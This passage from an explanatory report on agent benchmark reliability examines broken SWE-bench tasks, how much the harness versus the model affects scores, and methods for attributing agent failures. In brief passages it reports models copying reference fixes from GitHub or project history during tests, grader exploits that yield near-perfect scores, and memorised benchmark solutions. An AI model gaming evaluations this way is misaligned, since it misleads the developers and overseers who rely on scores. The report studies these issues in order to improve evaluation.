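OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken,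 or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

Some of the faults are small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the description correctly would fail, so its failure would be poor evidence about context learning.

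OpenAI has an interest in how its models score on these benchmarks, and it chose the first sample based on its own model's failures. But it published worked examples that others can check, and it used outside reviewers for both audits. The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that many failures on these benchmarks are not caused by the agent.

### What a pass can hide

Even a pass may not mean that every stage worked. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best agent must have passed some broken ones.

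Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check only part of what the description asks for. An agent could get full credit for an incomplete fix, even if it misunderstood the rest of the task. OpenAI's engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

A model may also have memorised solutions. In its first audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the SWE-bench Verified tasks, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text and fix of one task when given only the task's identifier.

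Knowledge from training can help a model pass a test that would otherwise be unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required the `edit_only` parameter, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and the model added it. Because this detail came from the model's weights and not from the context, counting the pass as context learning would credit the wrong ability.

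An agent can also look up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history of changes. Copying the solution takes some skill at retrieval and tool use, but the agent doesn't have to work out the fix.

At worst, an agent can pass without doing any of the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) examined ten agent benchmarks, including AgentBench, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, and found that simple ways of exploiting the grader could produce nearly perfect scores on nine of them. This shows how vulnerable the graders are, but it is little evidence of how often agents exploit them in ordinary tests. An agent can also pass without doing the task or exploiting the grader. Zhang and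 colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of 115 shopping tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, because the correct outcome in those five tasks is to leave the records unchanged.

Wrongly failed and wrongly passed tasks can partly cancel out. If s is the true solve rate, f the share of good solutions that the grader rejects and g the share of bad ones it accepts, then:

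reported score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

If an agent truly solves 36% of its tasks, and the grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, the reported score is 35.2%. That is close to the true rate, but nearly one in five passes is an incorrect solution, and about one in nine failures is a correct one. A developer who studied individual runs to find the agent's weak stage would be relying on pass and fail labels that contain both kinds of error.

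## How much of an agent's score comes from the harness?

Changing only the harness around a model can move its score by less than one point or by more than 30. Estimates of the harness's overall importance also vary widely. One team found that it affected scores far more than the model did, while another attributed 0.3% of the variance to it. Much of this disagreement comes from what the teams compared and how they calculated the harness's share.

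### Dividing up the variation

To measure the harness's share, a tester runs several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks, and repeats every combination. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents for medical work, write the average score from one run through the tasks as:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect, α, is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β is the same for the harness. The interaction, γ, is the difference between the average score for a particular pair of model and harness and the sum μ + α + β. It is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. The last term, ε, is how far the score from one run lies above or below the average for its pair.

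Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all the runs gives four sums, which together equal the total variation:

total = model + harness + interaction + repeated runs

Dividing each sum by the total gives its share. The sums add up exactly to the total if every model runs in every harness the same number of times.

Two imaginary models, each run twice in two harnesses, show how this works. The individual runs are in brackets.

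| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 49 (47, 51) | 55 (53, 57) | 52 |
| Model Y | 45 (43, 47) | 63 (61, 65) | 54 |
| Average | 47 | 59 | 53 |

The models' averages lie 1 point from the overall average of 53, and the harnesses' averages lie 6 points from it. For model X in the simple harness, these differences alone would give 53 − 1 − 6 = 46. X averages 49 there, so the interaction is 3 points, and it is 3 or −3 for the other model-harness pairs too. Each run lies 2 points from its pair's average. The squares of these four differences are 1, 36, 9 and 4, which add up to 50, so the model accounts for 2% of the variation, the harness for 72%, the interaction for 18% and repeated runs for 8%.

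Model X wins by 4 points in the simple harness, and model Y wins by 8 in the elaborate one. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would show only one of these rankings. The ranking reverses because the interaction between model and harness is larger than the model effect. The harness effect is also large, but it raises both models equally and so does not change their order.

### The case for the harness

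In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does. The harness builds the context, so it controls whether an important detail is still there 40 steps later and whether an error message comes back in a usable form.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness for that benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The six leading models in SEAL were within 4.9 points of each other, about half the 9.5 points Claude gained by changing harness. They took these figures from a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

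It is also unclear how much of the 9.5-point gain reflects better coding. The fixes for SWE-bench Pro's tasks are public, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. A harness that makes it easier to reach the web could therefore raise a model's score without helping it program. This may not be why Claude did better in Claude Code, but a comparison with open network access cannot rule it out.

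Differences between harnesses are larger still on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs the same models in several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. These results show how much an unsuitable harness can lower a model's score, but few developers would choose a general-purpose harness for programming if it halved their score. Epoch AI, an independent research group, compared harnesses that people might seriously consider and found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

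Some other evidence comes from companies' reports of improvements to their own agents. LangChain raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt and adding software that checked the model's work. Vercel reported that an agent's score on the company's own tasks rose from 80% to 100% after it cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. Companies have less reason to publish changes that made no difference, so these examples probably overstate the typical effect.

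Public leaderboards contain more entries, though they are not experiments either. Gorinova and colleagues at the company Tessl list nine Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6, ranging from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that on the SWE-bench leaderboard, a model's best and worst scores with different harnesses typically differ by 15.6 points, and a harness's best and worst scores with different models typically differ by 12.0. But resubmissions of the same harness with the same model also differ, typically by 5.4 points. One harness running Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 198 solved tasks to 314 because its makers kept improving it without changing its name.

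Teams with different budgets and skills built these harnesses, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They ran three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the prompt, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised old steps, searched them for relevant material and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

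| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues found that the variance across harnesses for a given model was, on average, 7.8 times the variance across models for a given harness. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the harness accounts for 87% of the variation in the same runs, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, the model for 3% and repeated runs for 1%.

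The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the experiment's design, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is universal. They picked these three models because a public leaderboard rated them almost equal, and they deliberately left the minimal harness without retries or checks. They counted six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The experiment is good evidence that the harness can matter more than the choice between evenly matched models, but it can't show how often this happens with the models and harnesses people normally choose between.

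### Evidence that the model matters more

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models in three existing harnesses on all 642 tasks of their corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
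|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction for 0.4%. The remaining 65% came from differences between attempts that none of these explain. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

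GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little room to improve, since both solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every harness. Inkling had more room, and its scores differed by 7.5 points across harnesses. The small average effect of the harness may therefore be due as much to how easy the benchmark has become as to the harnesses themselves.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a simple command-line harness, and in its developer's own harness. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the estimated model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by the harness effects. But the models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide spread was almost inevitable. Codex also ran only with GPT models and Claude Code only with Claude models,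 which makes it harder to tell whether a harness is good in general or just suits the models it ran with.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested nearly every combination of 12 models and five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The study ran 53,100 attempts in November 2026. Average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across models. For the 11 models tested in every harness, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in average scores, the harness for 0.36% and the interaction between them for 4.0%.

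These averages hide large effects on particular models. Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The order of the two leading models also changed with the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code. This is the same kind of reversal as in the imaginary grid, but it comes from two current models with 900 attempts at each combination of model and harness.

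Several of the people who wrote ShellBench maintain OpenClaw, the harness that ranked first by a hundredth of a point. The ranking also depended on the grading criteria. Many tasks required the answer to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in Codex solely because it left out some of these names, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. Part of the apparent harness effect is therefore a difference in how well the answers fit a particular rubric.

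Wang and colleagues found a harness effect between the two extremes when they ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores and repeated runs for 18%. The harness accounted for 12% and its interaction with the model for another 12%, and no harness was best for every model.

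*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pools results from several agent leaderboards. Task difficulty explains about 33% of the variance and differences between benchmarks about 26%, while the interaction between model and harness explains only about 1%. The harness's own share is uncertain because most of the harnesses appear in only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether low scores come from a weak harness or a hard benchmark.

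### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the shares measure different things. The 0.3% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is a share of the variance in single attempts, most of which comes from task difficulty and chance. The other experiments mainly compare average scores, and averaging cancels out much of that variance. If Dan and colleagues' model, harness and interaction shares are rescaled to add up to 100%, the harness accounts for about 9%.

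| Models and harnesses compared | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 3 similar models, 3 purpose-built harnesses | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues: 5 open-weight models, 5 existing harnesses | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Dan and colleagues: 3 open-weight models, 3 existing harnesses | 80% | 9% | 11% | Not separate |
| Koc and colleagues: 11 models of very different ability, 5 existing harnesses | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% | Not separate |
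| Koc and colleagues: only the 5 best models | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% | Not separate |

The choice of models explains much of what remains. Suppose model X in the imaginary grid scored 40 points lower in both harnesses. The elaborate harness would still add 12 points on average, but the models would be so far apart that the model's share would rise from 2% to 90% and the harness's would fall from 72% to 7%. The last two rows of the table show the same effect with real agents. When Koc and colleagues kept only the five best models, the harness's share rose from 0.4% to 16.5%. The harness therefore matters more to someone choosing between leading models than the full ShellBench comparison suggests.

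The choice of harness matters just as much. Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model decide what to search for, read and change. Zhang and colleagues compared a bare harness with one that manages the history, checks the work and undoes mistakes. The more of these jobs a harness takes over, the more it can raise a weak model's score. ComtradeBench's original harness is an extreme case, doing so much that all models score the same.

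Some models may also do better in the harness they trained with because, as Gorinova and colleagues point out, a developer may tune a model to particular conventions for using tools. Results from Harbor-Index, 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from their 54 benchmarks, are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, and Claude and Gemini also did better in their developers' harnesses. GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3, whose developers did not make Claude Code, did slightly worse there than in Terminus-2. In ShellBench, all three OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Claude Code, where they made more than twice their average number of tool calls across the harnesses.

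Models don't always score best in their own developer's harness. Both DeepSeek models and Kimi K3.1 Pro had their best ShellBench scores in Claude Code. In Gorinova and colleagues' list, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in any of the eight other harnesses. Training probably explains part of why the best harness differs between models, but none of these comparisons varied the training.

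Small samples also make it hard to tell how much of a score comes from the harness. In their audit of ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that made the case for the harness) ran three models in each of the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 15 customer service tasks once. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one harness and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks. But when they repeated one combination without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

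Chance alone could therefore produce a swing of 0.133, half of the largest swing (0.267), and the differences between harnesses were not statistically significant for any of the three models. All three did worst in the same harness, which is slightly better evidence that the effect is real. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a rough estimate, and quoting the 0.267 without the 0.133 would be a mistake.

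### Which abilities the harness affects

These percentages do not show whether the harness helped the model find more information, remember it, use it correctly or finish the task. Some of the experiments also looked for the cause.

Wang and colleagues found that the harness often determined whether the agent gave an answer at all. On two of their four kinds of task, the share of attempts that produced an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, most models' scores differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at medical calculations, so a low score there would be poor evidence that the model could not understand a patient's record.

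Swapping whole harnesses changes the prompt, tools and memory all at once, so Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. One test used long tasks on hospital websites, such as resolving a refused insurance claim. When they switched off summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6-35B's history exceeded the context limit in 67 of 72 attempts, and its success rate fell by 39 points. The same change made almost no difference on the medical calculations, which rarely reached the limit. The website tasks therefore depended on memory management, which a comparison of two commercial harnesses could not have shown.

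In another test, the model had to find hidden tools with a search function and then use them through a second, general-purpose command. Qwen usually found the right tool but then called it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculations. Qwen's score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS-120B made up to 15 points less progress on some tasks when the tools were hidden. These failures concern the format of a tool call, and neither retrieval nor context learning would fix them.

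Zhang and colleagues also read the logs of their experiment with the three coding harnesses. In the minimal harness, a model often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The improved harness kept relevant findings in the context. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted its patch. Zhang and colleagues say the improved harness constrained the models' behavior rather than adding to their knowledge.

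Changing only the search tool comes closest to testing retrieval. Morph reports that adding WarpGrep, a separate search agent, raised several models' SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. If nothing else changed, better searching must have caused the gain. But a small gain doesn't rule out retrieval problems, because WarpGrep might miss many of the same files the models missed.

### Estimating model and harness ability separately

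Running every model in every harness is expensive, and leaderboards usually contain only some of the combinations. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fill the gaps with item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations use for school exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, each student has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. Ge and colleagues split the agent's ability into two parts:

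P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₕ − β)

Here θₘ is the model's ability, θₕ is the harness's ability and β is the difficulty of the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability and the task's difficulty are both 1, a harness with an ability of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of success, while one with an ability of −0.5 gives 38%.

The method takes records of which agent solved which task and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain them. It can connect leaderboards through the models and harnesses they share. If one model appears on two leaderboards in different harnesses, its results help place both harnesses on the same scale. Ge and colleagues combined four programming benchmarks this way and checked the estimated model abilities against results from a fixed harness. The method can also predict how a model will do in a harness it has never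 run in, as long as both appear elsewhere in the data.

The formula has no interaction term, so a harness adds the same amount to every model's ability, and a model that is better in one harness must be better in all of them. This may predict most results well enough, and Ge and colleagues report that addition held up when they tested it. But the formula cannot represent GPT-6 Astra beating Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi and losing to it in Claude Code. Two of the four benchmarks also used a single harness for every model, so they provide little information about how harnesses differ.

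*Coding Agents Have Converged* also adds a model effect to a harness effect, using plain percentages. Its formula explains 98.9% of the variance in 20 SWE-bench entries, but it would fit well even if the true effects were not additive, because covering 10 harnesses and seven models gives it 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 results.

Neither approach divides the model's own ability any further, into retrieval and context learning for example.

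### What a fixed harness can and cannot do

A leaderboard can avoid much of this by running every model in the same harness. Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models on SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-bench's maintainers use it for their own comparison. Every model then gets the same instructions, command line and stopping rules, so no model can score higher because its developer gave it a better search tool or more retries.

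This makes the models comparable in that harness, and the result will often hold in others. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), an earlier comparison of 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks found that scores changed with the harness while the order of the agents stayed stable. Large gaps between models are therefore likely to persist in a different harness, though small gaps between the leaders may not, as ShellBench shows.

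Even a simple harness contains choices that suit some models better than others. Mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds by default, which is a problem for a model that tends to run long sets of tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept two kinds of comparison: one disclosed harness for all the models, or a grid in which every model runs in several. The grid requires more runs, but it can reveal interactions between model and harness that can't be detected with a single harness.

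Neither kind of harness separates retrieval from context learning. A simple harness makes the score depend more on the model because the model has to find the relevant file, understand it, write the fix and test it, but the score is a single pass or fail for all four steps.

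## Can the transcript of a run show what went wrong?

When a score doesn't show why a run failed, the most direct remedy is to have a person or another model read the transcript and label the mistake. The label helps a developer only if other readers would choose the same one and correcting the mistake would have made the run succeed.

### From endings to kinds of error

In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues labelled runs only by how they ended: the agent finished normally, exceeded the context limit, sent a badly formatted reply, chose an action that was not allowed, or used up its turns. A program can assign these labels without understanding the task. But in the knowledge graph tasks, the label for running out of turns can cover both an agent that never found the right relation and one that found it but didn't recognise it.

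In 2024 the developers of SWE-agent, a programming harness, used labels more specific to the task. They had a language model sort failed runs by whether the agent had missed the right file, found the file but not the place to edit, written a wrong or overly narrow fix, failed to recover from a bad edit, or given up early. About half of the failed runs had wrong or overly narrow fixes, which suggests that finding the code was not the main obstacle.

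Labels of this kind can still overlap. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses a program to label failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. If a patch misses part of the necessary change and also breaks something else, the program records only a "partial fix". The label "wrong localization" means that the agent edited the wrong file or function, whether it never opened the right file or read it and dismissed it.

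Much of the recent research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another. MAST, a taxonomy for such systems, groups 14 failure modes into specification problems, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify results. Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than sixty error categories from MAST and 26 other papers and merged them into six clusters. They acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

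*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) labelled local errors in 1,828 transcripts, over half of them from MAST's collection. Local errors are ones that agents correct, work around or carry forward, and no single one decides the outcome of the run. Three people developed eight error types from 45 transcripts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the full set.

| Error type | What happens | Share of 3,044 errors |
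|---|---|---|
| Failed tool use | A tool call fails or returns unusable output | 24.5% |
| Wrong action | The action doesn't suit the current state of the task | 23.0% |
| Unnecessary action | The agent repeats itself or does something of little value | 16.4% |
| Hallucination | The agent invents information or evidence | 15.3% |
| Incomplete action | The action lacks a necessary detail or follow-up | 9.1% |
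| Reasoning error | The agent draws a wrong conclusion or misses evidence | 8.6% |
| Misunderstanding | The agent misunderstands the task or its role | 2.8% |
| Malformed output | The text has a formatting fault, but the run continues | 0.2% |

None of these types exactly matches retrieval or context learning. "Reasoning error" comes closest to failed context learning, but it also includes repeating a strategy that has already failed.

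Two people checked Gemini's error labels on 45 transcripts. Of the 73 errors that both reviewed, they independently accepted 64 and agreed on the type of 84.4% of those. They also noticed 21 errors that Gemini had missed, but only five of these were found by both people. Readers therefore mostly agree about errors that someone has pointed out, but much less about which errors to point out. Models also differ about which errors to flag. When three other models labelled a sample of 90 transcripts, at least two confirmed only 69% of the errors that Gemini had flagged there. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that model judges can disagree about why a run failed even when given identical inputs and definitions.

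An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Huang and colleagues found local errors in 75.2% of the failed runs, but also in 54.3% of the successful ones.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can name the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their transcripts average about 9 steps. The other transcripts come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average about 52 steps.

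Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed. The published dataset has one correct answer per failure, so a model may get no credit for picking a step that one of the experts originally favoured.

GPT-4o's best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent, when it read the whole transcript at once, and 14.2% for identifying the step, when it read one step at a time. On the short transcripts, reading the whole transcript at once gave lower step accuracy than random guessing.

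Results have improved considerably since then. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods with current models in November and added their own. CoLFA traces the final result back through handoffs between agents and through recurring distinctive numbers or phrases. It then gives the model the selected steps in detail and the rest in outline. The table compares CoLFA with two other methods from 2026: RAFFLES, which Luo and colleagues reran, and the one in *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps.

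| Method | Agent, short transcripts | Agent, long transcripts | Step, short transcripts | Step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole transcript, GPT-4o | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Whole transcript, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.5% | 62.1% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 68.0% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 29.1% |
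| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 62.1% | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.3% | 62.1% | 54.8% | 29.3% |

In the rows for GPT-4o, Claude and GLM, the model also had the correct answer to the original question. A much newer model tripled the simplest method's step accuracy on short transcripts but did not improve it on long ones, where using a better method did. Over the whole dataset, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash found the right step 46.7% of the time. This fell to 39.1% when Luo and colleagues gave the same model the complete text of every step, so the model doing the diagnosis evidently has trouble using a long context too.

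Agents now often run longer than the systems in Who&When. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, this time without giving it the correct answers. CoLFA identified the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results for single agents that search the web. With its method, GPT-5.5 found the exact step containing the critical error in 44.9% of 1,243 failed runs. But these runs included only failures whose critical error an annotator could identify from the transcript, so ordinary failures are probably harder to diagnose.

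Unreliable labels may still be useful in aggregate. In the hand-designed system, all three of the original GPT-4o methods most often blamed the same agent as the experts did. That might be enough for a developer deciding which component to improve first, but only if the wrong labels aren't systematically biased. A judge that regularly called misreadings "retrieval errors" would lead the developer to fix the search tool, no matter how many runs it labelled.

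### One failure with two labels

Suppose the refund agent handles the broken headphones like this:

1. It mistypes the order number, gets an error message and looks up the correct number.
2. It searches for the refund policy and opens the right document. The 60-day limit for faulty goods is now in its context.
3. The model writes that the 30-day return period has passed, and searches for exceptions.
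4. The search returns an outdated help page, which says that customers must report faults within 30 days. The agent opens it.
5. The agent tells the customer that a refund is not possible.

Readers could accurately call this either a retrieval error, because the agent ran an unnecessary search and based its answer on an outdated page, or a context-use error, because the right clause was already in the context and the model failed to apply it.

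When bad evidence first appears in a tool's result, Liang and colleagues' annotators blame the step that made the call if the call itself was a mistake. Otherwise, they blame the first step that misused the result. If a run has several flaws, they choose the earliest one that established the failure. Annotators following these rules would blame step 3 here. But step 3 contains both the misreading and the search that followed from it, so two annotators could agree on the step and still disagree on the label.

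Memory could also be the cause, if the harness dropped the clause when it compacted the history after step 2. Checking this would require a log of each full prompt, because a log of the messages would show that the clause had arrived but not whether it was still in the prompt at later steps.

The misreading is visible only because the model wrote down its reasoning. Liang and colleagues used only open-weight models because those models' transcripts include explicit reasoning. Without that reasoning, the transcript would show an agent that opened the right policy and then searched again. A reader could suppose that the agent overlooked the clause, or that it read the clause but doubted that one silent earpiece counts as a fault.

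A transcript shows what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on, as Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Evidence to Action*. For each of 656 tasks, they therefore list the facts that an agent must establish before it acts, and a program checks only whether each fact appeared in the context in time and concerned the right person, order or payment. The amount of one charge doesn't count as evidence about another, even if the two amounts match.

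With this method, Lin and colleagues found that agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the necessary evidence. Once an agent had the evidence for a single action, it usually carried out the action correctly. In the headphones case, the check would show that the agent retrieved the 60-day rule before it refused the refund. That would rule out the simplest retrieval failure, never finding the policy, but it would not show how much the outdated page affected the decision.

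### First error, decisive error and visible symptom

The first error in the headphones run is the mistyped order number, which the agent corrected. The visible symptom is the refusal in step 5, or the missing refund in the shop's records. The decisive error, the one that led to the failure, may lie anywhere between the two. Jarmak warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a failure with explaining it. To avoid blaming either the first error or the last visible one, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) checks whether the agent later repaired each error and whether that error lies on the path to the final failure. Under its rules, retrying the same query does not count as a change of strategy.

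Zhang and colleagues, the team behind Who&When, define the decisive error through a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. Then:

step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. Under this definition, correcting a step also makes all later actions correct. Taken literally, this makes the first error decisive in every solvable task, because correcting it would leave no errors in the run. Even the mistyped order number would qualify. The experts who labelled Who&When instead read the logs and looked for the most serious mistake.

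A stricter definition requires a step after which the run can no longer succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested for such steps in failed customer service runs from τ-bench, checking after each change the agent made to the database whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, contained such a step. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, as the headphones agent did when it refused a refund it could still have issued.

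For those runs, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, its accuracy fell to near chance. A high attribution score may reflect where annotators usually put their labels, so a fair comparison should include such a rule.

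### Rerunning from a corrected step

A step caused a failure if the run would have gone differently without it. A tester can check this by restoring the situation before that step, correcting the step and letting the same agent continue. Because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, the tester also has to find out how often the agent would succeed on a second try without the correction.

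Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure both. They score a proposed correction as:

causal repair = success rate with the corrected action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures that smaller models produced consistently in a simulated online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They asked 13 leading models to read each transcript and propose one replacement action. The agent then continued five times from the original action and five times from each replacement. Grok 4.7's replacements raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5's raised it the least, by 32.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

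As a control, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without subtracting the control result, they would have credited a useless diagnosis with those successes.

In one of these failures, an agent had paid compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five when it repeated the original step. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none when it repeated the original step. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the number of successes from three to none.

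The new email corrects an action and the order lookup adds information, but both repaired the same run, so a successful rerun doesn't identify one cause or one weak ability. Across all the failures, having the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 points, and redoing the faulty operation raised it by 46.5. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair may work without addressing the earliest cause. In the headphones case, replacing the refusal with an $80 refund would make the run succeed whether the agent had misread the policy or never found it.

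Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in seven set-ups, with 50 failed runs in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correction for a local error, and the system continued from there. In the control, the system continued from the same point with the error left in.

| System and benchmark | Failures rescued, error left in | Failures rescued, error corrected |
|---|---|---|
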